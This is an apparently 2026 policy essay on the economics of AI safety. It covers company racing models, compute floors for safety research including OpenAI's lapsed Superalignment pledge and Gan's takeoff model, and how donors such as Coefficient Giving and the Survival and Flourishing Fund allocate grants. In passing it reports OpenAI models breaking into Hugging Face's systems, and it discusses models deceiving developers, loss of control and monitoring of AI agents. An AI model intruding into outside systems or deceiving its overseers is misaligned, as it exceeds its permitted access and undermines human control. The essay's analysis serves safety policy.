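The companies respond by going twice as fast. Their expected profits double and the chance of catastrophe stays the same. With two companies, the compute they put into safety falls from 67 units to 33, because each unit of speed is now less dangerous.

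The high percentages come from the simple formula and aren't forecasts. The offset isn't always complete. If the danger halved again, two companies would want to put more than 100 units into speed. They have only 100, so the chance of catastrophe would fall to 50 percent. In the original two-company case, making each company liable for damages of 10 after a catastrophe would also lower the chance, from 67 to 53 percent.

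A donor who pays for safety research should ask whether companies will use the results to develop AI faster. If they do, the research reduces risk less than it would if their pace stayed the same. This resembles displacement, since the companies respond to the donor's work by doing less of their own.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology exceeds what safety methods can handle. In the paper's equilibrium, evenly matched companies pause if they are slightly beyond this limit but race if they are far beyond it, probably because the pause would be long. If capability is three units past the limit and safety advances by half a unit a year, the pause would last six years. In a version of the model where danger rises in proportion to the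 distance past the limit, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Anthropic uses similar reasoning to explain why it won't slow down alone. In The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic argue that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. The two models partly support this argument. In the simple one, if one of two companies cuts its speed from 16.7 to 10 units, the other speeds up to 20. This offsets half of the cut, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 67 to 60 percent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on whoever is ahead, so a pause by the company behind changes nothing at first. A pause by the leader limits the danger until its rival catches up, so Anthropic's argument is weakest when Anthropic is in the lead.

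### Can safety pay for itself?

Companies also have commercial reasons to invest in safety. An AI agent that damages a customer's systems can lose the company a contract, and a serious incident can bring lawsuits or new rules. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways. An analysis from Fudan University argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position, partly by setting limits on military use while working with the American government.

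AI companies have a commercial reason to fund some safety work. Suppose one project costs $10 million, saves the company $12 million by preventing incidents that customers would notice, and saves everyone else $100 million. The company will fund it. Another project also costs $10 million but saves the company only $4 million, because it addresses a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't customers. The company has no commercial reason to fund this second project, even though it saves everyone else $300 million, so a donor's or government's money is better spent there.

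Some safety measures directly reduce sales. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months. Stricter enforcement would put much of this revenue at risk. But some of these customers are probably rivals training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them.

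### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that for two weeks it stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

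The cost of the two-week pause depends on what OpenAI did with its chips and how much other work continued. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter, releasing every model two weeks late would cost up to about $900 million a quarter. A partial pause should cost less, especially if the company can use the idle chips to serve customers. The pause shows that a leading company will accept a short delay after a serious incident, but it is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would give up to prevent one.

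Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed some of the company's sacrifices in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft bill. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they included delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and getting into a dispute with the US Department of War. Calvin's own list included $500 billion of compute deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own.

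Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly to Anthropic, but thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases. Neither list shows how much Anthropic spends on safety research. For instance, filtering biology questions may prevent serious harm and lose customers without funding any safety research.

A pause adds to safety research only if the company moves people and chips into that research. If a company with Anthropic's split moved half of its capability compute to safety for two weeks, its safety teams would get nearly 16 weeks' worth of their usual compute on top of their normal share. Few teams could use that much well at short notice, so making good use of a pause would require planning experiments in advance.

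## Setting a minimum share of compute for safety

If competition leads AI companies to do too little safety research, one remedy is a floor, meaning a promise or law that reserves a set share of resources for that research. Proposals so far range from a twentieth to a third, but each is a share of a different total, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean more safety research.

### A share of what?

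OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. The following year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes.

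The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants the American government to set a minimum share of compute for safety. Under one option in its *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start lower, at about 5 percent, and the government would adjust both minimums using a measure of how capable the leading models are, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

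Suppose a company now has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 to serve customers. It had 20 units when it made a pledge like OpenAI's. The table shows what each proposal would require today, assuming the company divides its budget the same way as its compute.

| Proposal | Share | Of what | Safety compute required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | 4 units |
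| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third | Research and development budget | About 18 units |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 5%, rising to 25% | All compute | 5 units, rising to 25 |

The company already does more than the 20 percent pledge requires, because its compute has grown fivefold since the pledge. The 25 percent floor would require more compute than the one-third floor because it also counts the chips that serve customers. A one-third floor would require Anthropic to devote more than five times the 6 percent of research compute it reported.

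The proposals also differ in what they count as safety work. OpenAI's pledge covered work on future, much more capable systems, and the company said its work on the safety of existing products was additional. Bengio's one-third share includes work on ethical use. The AI Futures Project would count compute that a company donates to outside safety nonprofits.

### What became of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to lead the work and disbanded it in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to 20 percent, citing six people familiar with its work. They said the team got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budget rounds. OpenAI didn't respond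 to Kahn's questions.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but people who gave their names supported the main point. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence in the company. One said the problem had existed from the start. In either case, the team couldn't enforce the public promise of chips without a powerful ally.

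The promise was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team very little until the middle of 2026.

In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it didn't plan to, what percentage it was dedicating instead. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent to "safety-related research over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman then wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire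 company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

Altman's version of the pledge is easier to keep in one respect, because "safety efforts" could include the product work that OpenAI had called additional in 2023. But he also left out "secured to date", which makes it harder to keep, since 20 percent of a fast-growing company's total compute is far more than 20 percent of what it had in July 2023. The original announcement said that many teams would contribute, so extending the pledge to the whole company isn't clearly a retreat. There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team didn't get the compute. Whether OpenAI as a whole reached 20 percent on any definition is unknown, because neither statement included a figure for the compute it had used.

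### Gan's model

Suppose a regulator does enforce a floor. The extra chips must come from somewhere, and Gan's model compares the two possible sources. A company divides its compute so that

x + s + i = 1

where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share that serves customers. The starting split is 50, 5 and 45 percent.

The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months. It begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at a speed of

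φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The elasticity, ε, is one half, so speed depends on the square root of the compute in capability research.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan separates it into two kinds of risk. State risk builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, because a model in use keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly the company does it. A slower company therefore faces more state risk and the same step risk. The total risk per month is

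[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where h is state risk, k is step risk and S is the stock of safety knowledge. More knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion. Half of the learning at the starting split happens without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

### Moving five points into safety

Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by ½ × (√2 − 1), or about 21 percent, no matter who gives up the chips.

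If the compute comes from customers, their share falls from 45 to 40 percent, and new capabilities still arrive on schedule. In the model, the value of services is proportional to the square root of the compute used to provide them. Since √(40/45) is 0.943, customers lose 5.7 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, or about one average month's worth.

If they come from capability research, its share falls from 50 to 45 percent. Since √(45/50) is 0.949, research is 5.1 percent slower at any given date and level of capability. The company finishes about 18 days late. The delay would be 29 days if research stayed 5.1 percent below its normal speed throughout, but the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

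Customers lose something in this case too, even though they keep their 45 percent. Better models reach them later, and so do the chips that capability research no longer needs once it is finished. The size of that loss depends on whether those chips can serve customers. Applying Gan's formulas to the five-point move gives these results:

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
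|---|---|---|
| Research / safety / customers | 50 / 10 / 40 | 45 / 10 / 45 |
| End of takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 18.6 |
| Services lost, if all freed chips can serve customers | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Services lost, if none can | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Modelled chance of catastrophe (75% before the move) | 65% | 63% |

Slowing capability research reduces the risk slightly more, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability level. But if customers could use the freed chips, they lose almost twice as much, which is too much for two more points of risk reduction. If they couldn't, they lose nearly the same amount either way, and capability research is the better source of compute.

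### The 63.5 percent threshold

Gan's main comparison uses a larger transfer, in which customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period, enough to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. He then asks whether the next chip should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on what share of the company's compute could serve customers once capability research has finished. If that share is above 63.5 percent, taking the chip from customers yields more safety per unit of service lost, and if it is below, the chip should come from capability research.

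In Gan's two main cases, the figure is either 95 percent (everything except the safety share) or 45 percent (no more than customers had at the start). So the compute for safety should come from customers in the first case and from capability research in the second. This figure is separate from the earlier threshold of about 64 percent, which applies to the share of compute already in capability research.

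The threshold is very sensitive to how the model values customer services. Gan assumes that their value rises with the square root of compute. With a fourth root, the value of extra compute falls off faster and the threshold rises to 240 percent, so the chips should come from capability research however much compute customers can use. If value rises with compute to the power of three quarters, the threshold drops to 43 percent and the chips should come from customer services in both cases. Gan describes the exponent as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. Short-run data on how customers respond to prices suggest that the value of extra compute falls off quickly, which favours taking the chips from capability research, though he warns that long-run responses may be larger.

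The size of the transfer also matters, because each further chip customers give up is worth more to them. Once they have lost about 30 percent of their services, capability research should supply the next chip even if customers could use everything it frees.

### Spending early

Gan also looks at when the company should use its safety compute. In every row of the table, customers give up 11.5 percent of services and capability research keeps its 50 percent.

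| Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (the starting split) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% once capability reaches 0.3 | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages, starting above a third and falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early spending does better for two reasons. The earlier knowledge is gained, the more risk it can reduce. Customers also lose less early on, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. A fixed share falls almost seven points short of the possible reduction in risk.

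If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14 percent.

These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75 percent starting risk comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent, another figure from the same example. With that setting, the twelve-stage plan removes about 49 percent of the total hazard whether the starting risk is 75, 25, 10 or 5 percent. The near-halving therefore results mostly from an assumption about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

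The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a version where it continues, a fixed safety share paid for by customers leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

A more specific objection to spending early is the AI Futures Project's view that a slowdown is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the risk is higher and more capable AI systems can help with alignment research. In Gan's main scenario, better models make capability research ten times as productive but don't make safety research any more productive. He shows that the case for putting safety first can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. That doesn't seem far-fetched if AI can make capability research ten times as productive. Anyone who expects AI to do much of the alignment research should put less weight on this part of Gan's results.

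### Relabelling, spillover and waste

A company can meet a floor by relabeling its work. The company in the earlier example of mixed work could meet a 10 percent floor just by switching from the strictest rule for what counts as safety to a looser one.

The minimum share for customers has a similar weakness. An AI company could sell computing time to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The chips would count as serving a customer while helping to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

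Even correctly labelled safety research can speed up capability, an effect called spillover. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 percent safety floor would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percentage points of compute on capability research. In Gan's speed equation, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33. If spillover makes the effective share 10 percent, the period lasts about 28 months, so about a third of the delay is lost.

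Gan tested fixed shares against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten versions where safety research didn't spill over into capability, a regulator who had to choose the shares in advance did almost as well as one who knew which version was true, with a chance of catastrophe at most 0.3 percentage points higher. With spillover, the gap reached 5.9 points in his main case, because an informed regulator would have known that it could require more safety compute. Knowing whether spillover was present closed that gap, but knowing whether safety research was weak didn't narrow it. If auditors can study only one thing about a company's safety research, these results suggest studying how much it helps capability.

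Even honest safety research with no spillover has diminishing returns. In Gan's model, raising the safety share of compute from 5 to 10 percent adds 21 points to the speed of learning, from a starting speed of 100. Raising it from 20 to 25 percent adds only 12. Five times the safety share produces about 1.6 times the learning. That curve is an assumption as well, but some flattening is likely because people have to design the experiments and understand the results.

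The compute set aside by a fixed percentage also grows with the company. If total compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent is eight times as much compute after 18 months, whether or not the safety teams have grown. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, 25 percent of compute would cost about $4.5 billion a year, more than twice what all the donors counted earlier expect to give that year. A safety team that couldn't make good use of that much would still have to keep the chips running, and customers or other researchers would go without them. Letting companies donate the surplus to outside researchers would help, if those researchers have enough experiments to run.

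### Checking the share from outside

An auditor has to find out how many chips a company has, which of them serve customers, and which of the rest are used for safety research. The first two are easier to establish. Gan cites work showing that outsiders can detect and count large amounts of compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or runs one. Separating safety research from capability research requires someone who can see what each project is for.

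Companies don't yet keep records that would make this simple. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6 percent figure depended on best-effort labels. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors to assess the companies' controls, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

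The AI Futures Project proposes auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee, backed up by harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers. The auditors would check that the company had published the results and, with approved exceptions, the code. They wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really about safety. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so.

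This is cleverer than asking auditors to sort the projects, but it has two drawbacks. Companies won't want to use their best models and production code in experiments they have to publish, so the safety research may be less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. Publication also keeps one company from having the gains of capability research to itself, but that research can still speed up the whole industry.

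An exact figure is probably impossible, since the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hoped for could exceed an entire 5 percent floor. A 25 percent floor would be easier to audit but would waste far more resources if badly designed. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a floor low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capability research, then raising it as auditors learn. It suggests pilots of 5 to 20 percent. That order makes sense, although auditors would learn little from a 5 percent pilot about how hard companies would try to evade a 25 percent floor.

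### Funding named tasks instead

A regulator could require specific safety work instead of a minimum share of compute. It might require a company to monitor every AI agent it uses internally, test each new model for attempts to deceive its developers, and pay outside teams to repeat the tests. An auditor can check whether the company has done these things without having to decide which of its other projects count as safety work.

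A rule that requires specific safety tasks also rewards efficiency. Suppose monitoring takes 3 percent of a company's compute and an engineer finds a way to do it with 1 percent. The company can then use the other 2 percent for whatever it likes, whereas a minimum share would require it to spend that compute on something else that counts as safety research, leaving no more for other uses than before.

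The drawback is that someone has to know which tasks to name. Saunders told the Senate that the Superalignment team "had to figure it out as we went along", and a regulator writing a list in July 2023 would have known less than the team did. A list can also go out of date within months, and companies may do only what is on it. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors, and let the company choose the measures. But it thinks such a limit may not encourage research that is useful only in the long run.

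Requiring named tasks therefore seems better for monitoring and testing, where regulators can describe the result they want, while guaranteeing an amount of compute seems better for open-ended research. Instead of a percentage, a company could promise a safety team a stated number of chip-hours each quarter and publish a record of any request it refused. At OpenAI, this arrangement would have shown outsiders within months whether the team was getting the compute it had been promised.

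## How donors choose what to fund

A donor can choose where its own money goes, but it can't make a company provide chips. It has to decide how much to give to AI rather than other causes, how good a proposal must be to win a grant, which proposals are that good, and how large each grant should be. The first decision affects the rest. For example, a donor that moves $100 million from malaria to AI can accept weaker AI proposals than before, but must reject malaria proposals it would once have funded.

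### AI or another cause

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient Giving looks for important, neglected problems where funding can lead to progress. Neglect matters because the first dollars spent on a problem usually do the most good. AI safety therefore becomes a weaker choice on this test as its funding grows, although the problem may also become more urgent.

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health. In 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026), so these charities and AI safety will each get about $1 billion. Coefficient's largest grant ever was its $212 million share of a $276 million joint grant to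 the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

The extra $825 million for GiveWell's charities would pay for five AI safety grants as large as Coefficient's largest. Dalva, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, called the increase a bad decision, but was much less opposed to it if it didn't take money from other causes. The increase probably has little effect on AI grants in 2026, because staff time limits Coefficient's AI team more than money does. If Coefficient had given GiveWell's charities $100 million less, most of that money would have stayed in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The opportunity cost is whatever the foundation would have funded with it later, which could include AI safety.

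### How a grant bar works

Coefficient's global health teams require a grant to produce CG$1,000 of benefit for every US dollar spent, where CG$ is Coefficient's own unit of benefit. The figure comes from Dylan Matthews of Coefficient, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) fundraising letter for Balsa Research, a small policy group Mowshowitz founded.

Matthews applied the bar to the Jones Act, an American law that keeps foreign ships out of trade between American ports. He concluded that Coefficient would pay $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the law ten years early, before counting benefits such as less pollution. Working backwards from his figures shows how the bar would treat a proposal:

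1. At the bar, $1.7 million has to buy CG$1.7 billion of expected benefit.
2. If a 1 percent chance of early repeal is worth CG$1.7 billion, early repeal itself is worth CG$170 billion.
3. Balsa wants to raise $650,000. A grant of that size clears the bar if it raises the chance of early repeal by about 0.4 percentage points.
4. If it raised the chance by only 0.2 points, the benefit would be CG$340 million, or about CG$520 per dollar. Coefficient should then refuse, because the same money would produce CG$650 million elsewhere.

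The bar saves a grantmaker from comparing each proposal with every other use of the money. In the earlier $10 million example, the bar was 8 units per million dollars, because any use worth less than that took money from something better.

The same rule applies to the size of a grant. Suppose a group asks for $3 million, and the first million would produce CG$1,500 per dollar, the second CG$1,100 and the third CG$700. The whole request averages CG$1,100 per dollar, which is above the bar, but the donor should give only $2 million because the third million would do more good elsewhere. If the project can't start with less than $3 million, the donor has to judge it by the average and should fund it in full.

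A donor who is short of staff will also refuse some proposals that clear the bar. Suppose a $5 million grant worth CG$1,200 per dollar and a $200,000 grant worth CG$2,000 per dollar would each take 50 hours to investigate. Compared with spending the same money at the bar of CG$1,000 per dollar, the large grant gains CG$1 billion and the small one gains CG$200 million. The grantmaker should investigate the large one first, even though it does less good per dollar.

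### Why AI safety grants are harder to score

Suppose a donor is considering a project to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Reasonable people could make either of these sets of guesses, which are invented for illustration:

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the method works | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that a leading company adopts it | 5% | 50% |
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe if adopted | 0.001 points | 0.1 points |
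| Expected cut in risk | 0.000005 points | 0.025 points |

The high result is 5,000 times the low one, so the project could be far above or far below almost any funding bar. It could also do harm if the method helped companies build more powerful models faster. Bed net charities have years of data on how many deaths the nets prevent, and they have no comparable risk of making malaria worse.

Comparing two AI safety projects is easier than comparing either with bed nets, because many of the unknowns affect both projects. If two methods would help the same companies with the same problem, and one is twice as likely to work, it is about twice as good whatever the risk of catastrophe turns out to be. Donors can therefore rank similar projects fairly well, but how they split money between causes depends much more on judgment.

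### Coefficient's largest grants

Coefficient Giving says it made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. Its September announcement named three large AI safety grants:

| Recipient | Grant | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | Alignment research at a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Technical research, including on controlling AI systems that may not be aligned |
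| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Benchmarks, data and the economics of AI |

They total about $300 million, or 30 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Epoch's grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, so Coefficient's yearly support for Epoch will be at least 2.7 times as high. Epoch's past work is good evidence of what its average dollar has achieved, but much of the new money is for expansion and new programmes, whose results are harder to predict.

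Coefficient Giving wants to grow without becoming too bureaucratic to change course, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It has shortened its investigations and requires fewer approvals for a typical grant. Whether that is wise depends on how many mistakes a longer review would catch. Suppose the delay from a three-month review reduces the value of good projects by 6 percent. If one proposal in five is worthless and the review catches half of those, it saves 10 percent of the money and is worth doing. If only one in twenty is worthless, the same review saves 2.5 percent, and approving sooner is better.

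Larger grants also justify more checking. A review that costs $500,000 in staff time and expert advice pays for itself on a $160 million grant if it improves the expected result by about 0.3 percent, not counting any delay. The same improvement on a $20,000 grant is worth $60.

A donor can keep some of the benefits of both speed and scrutiny by paying in stages. Coefficient described its quickly approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute as an initial grant, so it can see some results before giving more. With Resolution, it chose to commit a large sum from the start. If there were a 30 percent chance that an organisation's first year would show it wasn't worth continuing, paying $40 million first and holding back $120 million would save $36 million on average. But senior researchers may not leave secure jobs for an organisation with one year of funding.

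Coefficient says its grantmakers encouraged Redwood and Epoch to propose bigger plans. Such encouragement can uncover good projects that a cautious director would never have suggested, but a grantmaker who has encouraged a plan is poorly placed to judge it. A second opinion from someone who wasn't involved is probably most useful for grants like these.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2026 also from Moskovitz. It uses a method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The process works as follows:

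1. Applicants can request a Speculation Grant, a fast grant from someone with their own budget. Winning one guarantees a place in the next round.
2. Evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant showing how the value of the next dollar falls as the grant grows.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and adjust their curves.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the donor values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
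5. Software uses all the curves to calculate the grants.
6. The donor makes final changes.

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a newer platform that uses the same process. In the calculation it describes, participants take turns giving the next sum to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own curve, after counting what everyone else has already given.

Suppose a donor has $600,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. The table shows how much each recommender values every additional $100,000 an applicant receives.

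| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana: policy group | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana: training course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: policy group | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben: training course | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

They take turns giving $100,000:

| Turn | Recommender | Choice | Value | Best alternative |
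|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory | 10 | Policy group, 7 |
| 2 | Ben | Policy group | 8 | Training course, 7 |
| 3 | Ana | Laboratory | 8 | Policy group, 5 |
| 4 | Ben | Training course | 7 | Policy group, 6 |
| 5 | Ana | Laboratory | 6 | Policy group, 5 |
| 6 | Ben | Policy group | 6 | Training course, 5 |

The laboratory gets $300,000, the policy group $200,000 and the course $100,000. The last column is the opportunity cost of each choice, as that recommender sees it.

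Averaging the two sets of curves would instead give the laboratory and the policy group $300,000 each and the course nothing, because Ana thinks the course is worthless. Taking turns lets a project with one enthusiastic supporter win money, while averaging favours projects that everyone quite likes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives out some money based on individual recommenders' choices and some based on the average of everyone's curves, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The average, which the fund calls the "Synthetic Mean Recommender," supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI that year, which suggests broad support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got almost all of its $1.6 million from the three recommenders in one track of the round, and nothing from the average.

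Recommenders can gain by misstating their values. If Ben claimed that the policy group's first two grants were worth only 4.5 each, the software would have him fund the course twice while Ana paid the policy group's first $100,000. Each applicant would then get $200,000. The total value would rise from 33 to 35 by Ben's true values but fall from 36 to 30 by Ana's. Mowshowitz thinks people can't do this without making it obvious. That is plausible when a few recommenders discuss their curves for weeks, but false values would be harder to notice with dozens of donors.

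The curves can also show what more money would fund. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund calculated how it would have spent another $5 million, and then another $10 million after that.

| Organisation | From the next $5 million | From the $10 million after that |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | $780,000 | $170,000 |
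| METR (evaluations of AI models) | $220,000 | $990,000 |
| FAR.AI (technical research) | $250,000 | $360,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund (advocacy) | $90,000 | $750,000 |

SecureBio was among the first groups in line for funding, but it soon had most of the money the recommenders thought it could use well. METR came later in the order and could use more. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the fund used a simpler rule to divide the last $10 million among recommenders. Even so, a list of what a donor would fund next is useful to other donors, and few donors publish anything as useful.

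About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which depended on other donors giving too. The software scored applicants higher for accepting such a pledge, to account for the outside money. But a match adds little to the field if the other donors would have given the same money to another safety group anyway.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended far more in its main 2026 round than it had planned. The table uses the results that Manifund reports and the fund's own estimates, including its Main Track figure (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

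| Recommended by | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | $10.4 million |
| Total | $14–28 million | $63.1 million |

Tallinn provided $34.1 million, almost the same as in 2025, and Moskovitz provided the other $29 million. The growth therefore came from the new donor, but Tallinn's money alone would have exceeded the top estimate of $28 million by $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the later totals suggest that the fund has exceeded its top estimate in every round since late 2022 for which it has published results. Low estimates are a safe way to manage applicants' hopes, but they can mislead other donors. Someone who believed the fund would stop at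 $28 million might have paid for projects it was about to cover.

Freedom Track recommenders could support any eligible application, so the track's large total doesn't mean that half the money went to projects about freedom. In 2025, they directed $14 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million. The split between tracks mostly reflects whose judgment the donors trusted. In 2026, the three Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million each for the six in the Main Track.

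Twelve recommenders handled both rounds, so the average amount per person rose from $2.9 million to $5.3 million. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that even in the smaller round, he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

The main dispute was over who had the final say. According to Manifund, Ethan Ashkie, who heads the organisation that runs the process, acknowledged in September that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The organisation didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. Some of its messages suggested that the panel could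 veto grants, but the panel's advice wasn't binding.

At least three of the panel's members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received recommendations from the fund in 2025. People who run such organisations know the field well, but they may be judging rivals for the same money. In October, three days after announcing the round, the fund withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. He had already received a Speculation Grant.

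A donor is entitled to refuse work that it thinks will do harm. But if it has a rule about tone or reputation, it is better to apply that rule before evaluators spend weeks on their curves. Applying it afterwards wastes their time and makes the results harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a project was rejected on merit.

### Research or advocacy

Donors who choose AI still have to divide their money between technical research, policy research and political advocacy. Policy researchers work out which rules would help, and advocates try to get governments to adopt them. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money as going to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The AI share covers all three kinds of work and includes $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute.

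Some people in the field argue that research has plenty of money but advocacy doesn't. Their best argument is that private foundations such as Good Ventures can't legally pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, so much of the largest donors' money can't go to advocacy. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it suggests to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because they include work that Good Ventures can't or won't fund.

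Individual donors have to choose between research and lobbying, and taxes affect the choice. An American can usually deduct gifts to a research charity, but not gifts to a lobbying group. If the deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 gift to research costs the donor $65,000, so a $100,000 gift to lobbying has to do at least 1.54 times as much good to be the better choice. A project at the bottom of Coefficient's range does twice as much good, so it would pass, but not by much.

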